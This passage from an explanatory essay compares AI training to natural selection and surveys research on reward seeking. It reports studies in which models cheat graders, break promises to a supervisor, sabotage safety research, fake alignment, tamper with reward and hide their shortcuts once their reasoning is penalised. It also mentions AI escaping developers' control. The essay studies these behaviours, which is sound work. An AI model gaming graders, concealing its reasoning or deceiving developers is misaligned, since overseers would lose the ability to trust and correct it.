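Soubki and colleagues track such changes with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price developed to describe evolution. If a response always counts as having a trait or not having it, the equation reduces to

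change in T = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 for a response that follows the hint and 0 for one that doesn't, T is the average of s, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the responses that become more likely tend to follow the hint. Suppose 40% of responses follow the hint, and a step multiplies their probability by 1.15 and the probability of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.15 − 0.4 = 0.06, so the share rises to 46%. The formula for a gene variant's share of an asexual population gives the same answer.

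The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any process that makes some things more common and others less common. That includes gradient descent, which Pope thinks is very different from natural selection, so the equation doesn't settle whether training an AI is like natural selection. Soubki and colleagues say it accounts for past changes but can't predict later ones. It does show how rewarding only correct answers can strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward.

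### Three things a system could learn to pursue

Suppose developers reward a coding assistant when its programs pass automated tests, and longer programs happen to pass more often. The assistant could learn to pursue length, which correlates with the objective; passing the tests, which is the objective itself; or writing programs that do what users need, which is what the developers intended.

| What the assistant pursues | On an ordinary training task | When a short program would be best | When it believes the grader rewards something users dislike |
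|---|---|---|---|
| Long programs | Writes a long program that works | Writes a needlessly long program | Carries on as before |
| A high grade | Writes a long program that works | Writes a short program that works | Does what it thinks the grader rewards |
| What users need | Writes a long program that works | Writes a short program that works | Does what it thinks users want |

More ordinary tasks would not show which goal a system had learned. Moving the coin in CoinRun, like asking for a short program, exposes a system that pursues a correlate of the training objective. But an agent that went to the relocated coin might have been pursuing either the coin or the points.

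Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, generalize the point. They expect training to favour any motivation whose resulting behaviour causes training to strengthen it. People have variously predicted that powerful AI systems will pursue reward, have a patchwork of habits for different contexts, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for all three predictions is that such a system would score well in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the model leaves out how an AI system's motivations might change if it reflected on them. Stanovich's account of people is largely about that kind of change.

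### Aiming at the grade

Tooby and Cosmides doubted that a mind could work by pursuing fitness as its goal, but most of their reasons are weaker for an AI system in training. Unlike an act's effect on fitness, a grade usually arrives as a single number at the end of each task, and a language model may have read a great deal about how developers grade models. A model could also apply the rule "work out what the grader wants" to many different tasks, while "maximize your fitness" was not a usable rule for a hungry forager.

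In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader to test whether the models seek reward. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one version further on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another on documents that reversed these preferences. Both versions then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

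The copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and another authority's. In preliminary experiments that described only one authority's preferences, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a code style that European law was said to favour, because it inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law. When the documents described two opposed authorities, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks.

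Højmark and colleagues' test resembles the case of the man who still wants sex after a vasectomy. His beliefs about reproduction don't affect his desire, but the late o3 copy's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about its grade. In this respect, the copy was more like a maximizer of its selection criterion than people are of theirs.

These results come from coding tasks and from copies of o3 that had no safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The test also doesn't distinguish a system that pursues the grade for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it.

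Some evidence comes from less artificial settings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents' misbehavior during an evaluation seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

A system that pursues a high grade isn't necessarily dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such unintended goals to hunger, a drive that natural selection made powerful but that is now fairly easy to satisfy. On this view, a system is dangerous when escaping its developers' control is the best way to achieve its goals, and developers could often avoid the danger by satisfying those goals themselves.

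### What models learn from cheating

A model can get a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), a study published by Anthropic, examined what else a model learns when training rewards this behavior. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, attempt sabotage and pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do so. According to DAIR Academy's summary, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, the model pretended to share those aims in 50% of responses and sabotaged safety research in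 12% of cases.

The researchers then told the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

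I find this the most informative result for the comparison with evolution. Training rewarded nearly the same behaviour in both cases, but what the model learned from it depended on what the behaviour meant in context. Similarly, someone who bluffs at poker, where everyone accepts bluffing, needn't become a liar elsewhere. A system can therefore meet a selection criterion almost perfectly without the criterion determining its wider goals.

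Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to such broad misbehavior. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 sets of tasks that the company knew had exploitable graders. In simulated tests, the model was willing to take a range of harmful actions for reward, including tampering with the reward itself, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. It seems to have been pursuing the grade for the task at hand, whereas the 2025 model had also picked up harmful aims with no obvious connection to its score.

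### Training on the evidence

A model's written reasoning can help researchers work out what it is pursuing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. But the reasoning becomes less useful as evidence if training also shapes it.

That happened by accident in a run that Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to what a Google model wrote in its reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and not part of any production model, and signs of cheating in the solutions rose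 by 26%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

If cheating rose in line with those signs, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The penalty acted on the model's wording, which was what it measured. The model need not have planned to hide anything, since training could have made the incriminating words rarer without any such aim.

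A developer can also reward the wrong thing directly. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to look for hidden problems in other models. When they rewarded it for finding something worrying, it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with no planted problem, so that false alarms were no longer rewarded. Adding those models served much the same purpose as moving the coin in a few training levels.

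*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These models may have learned to do what users want, or they may have learned that graders now catch cheating. Researchers could investigate by repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment on the new models, with documents that say the grader has gone back to rewarding cheating.
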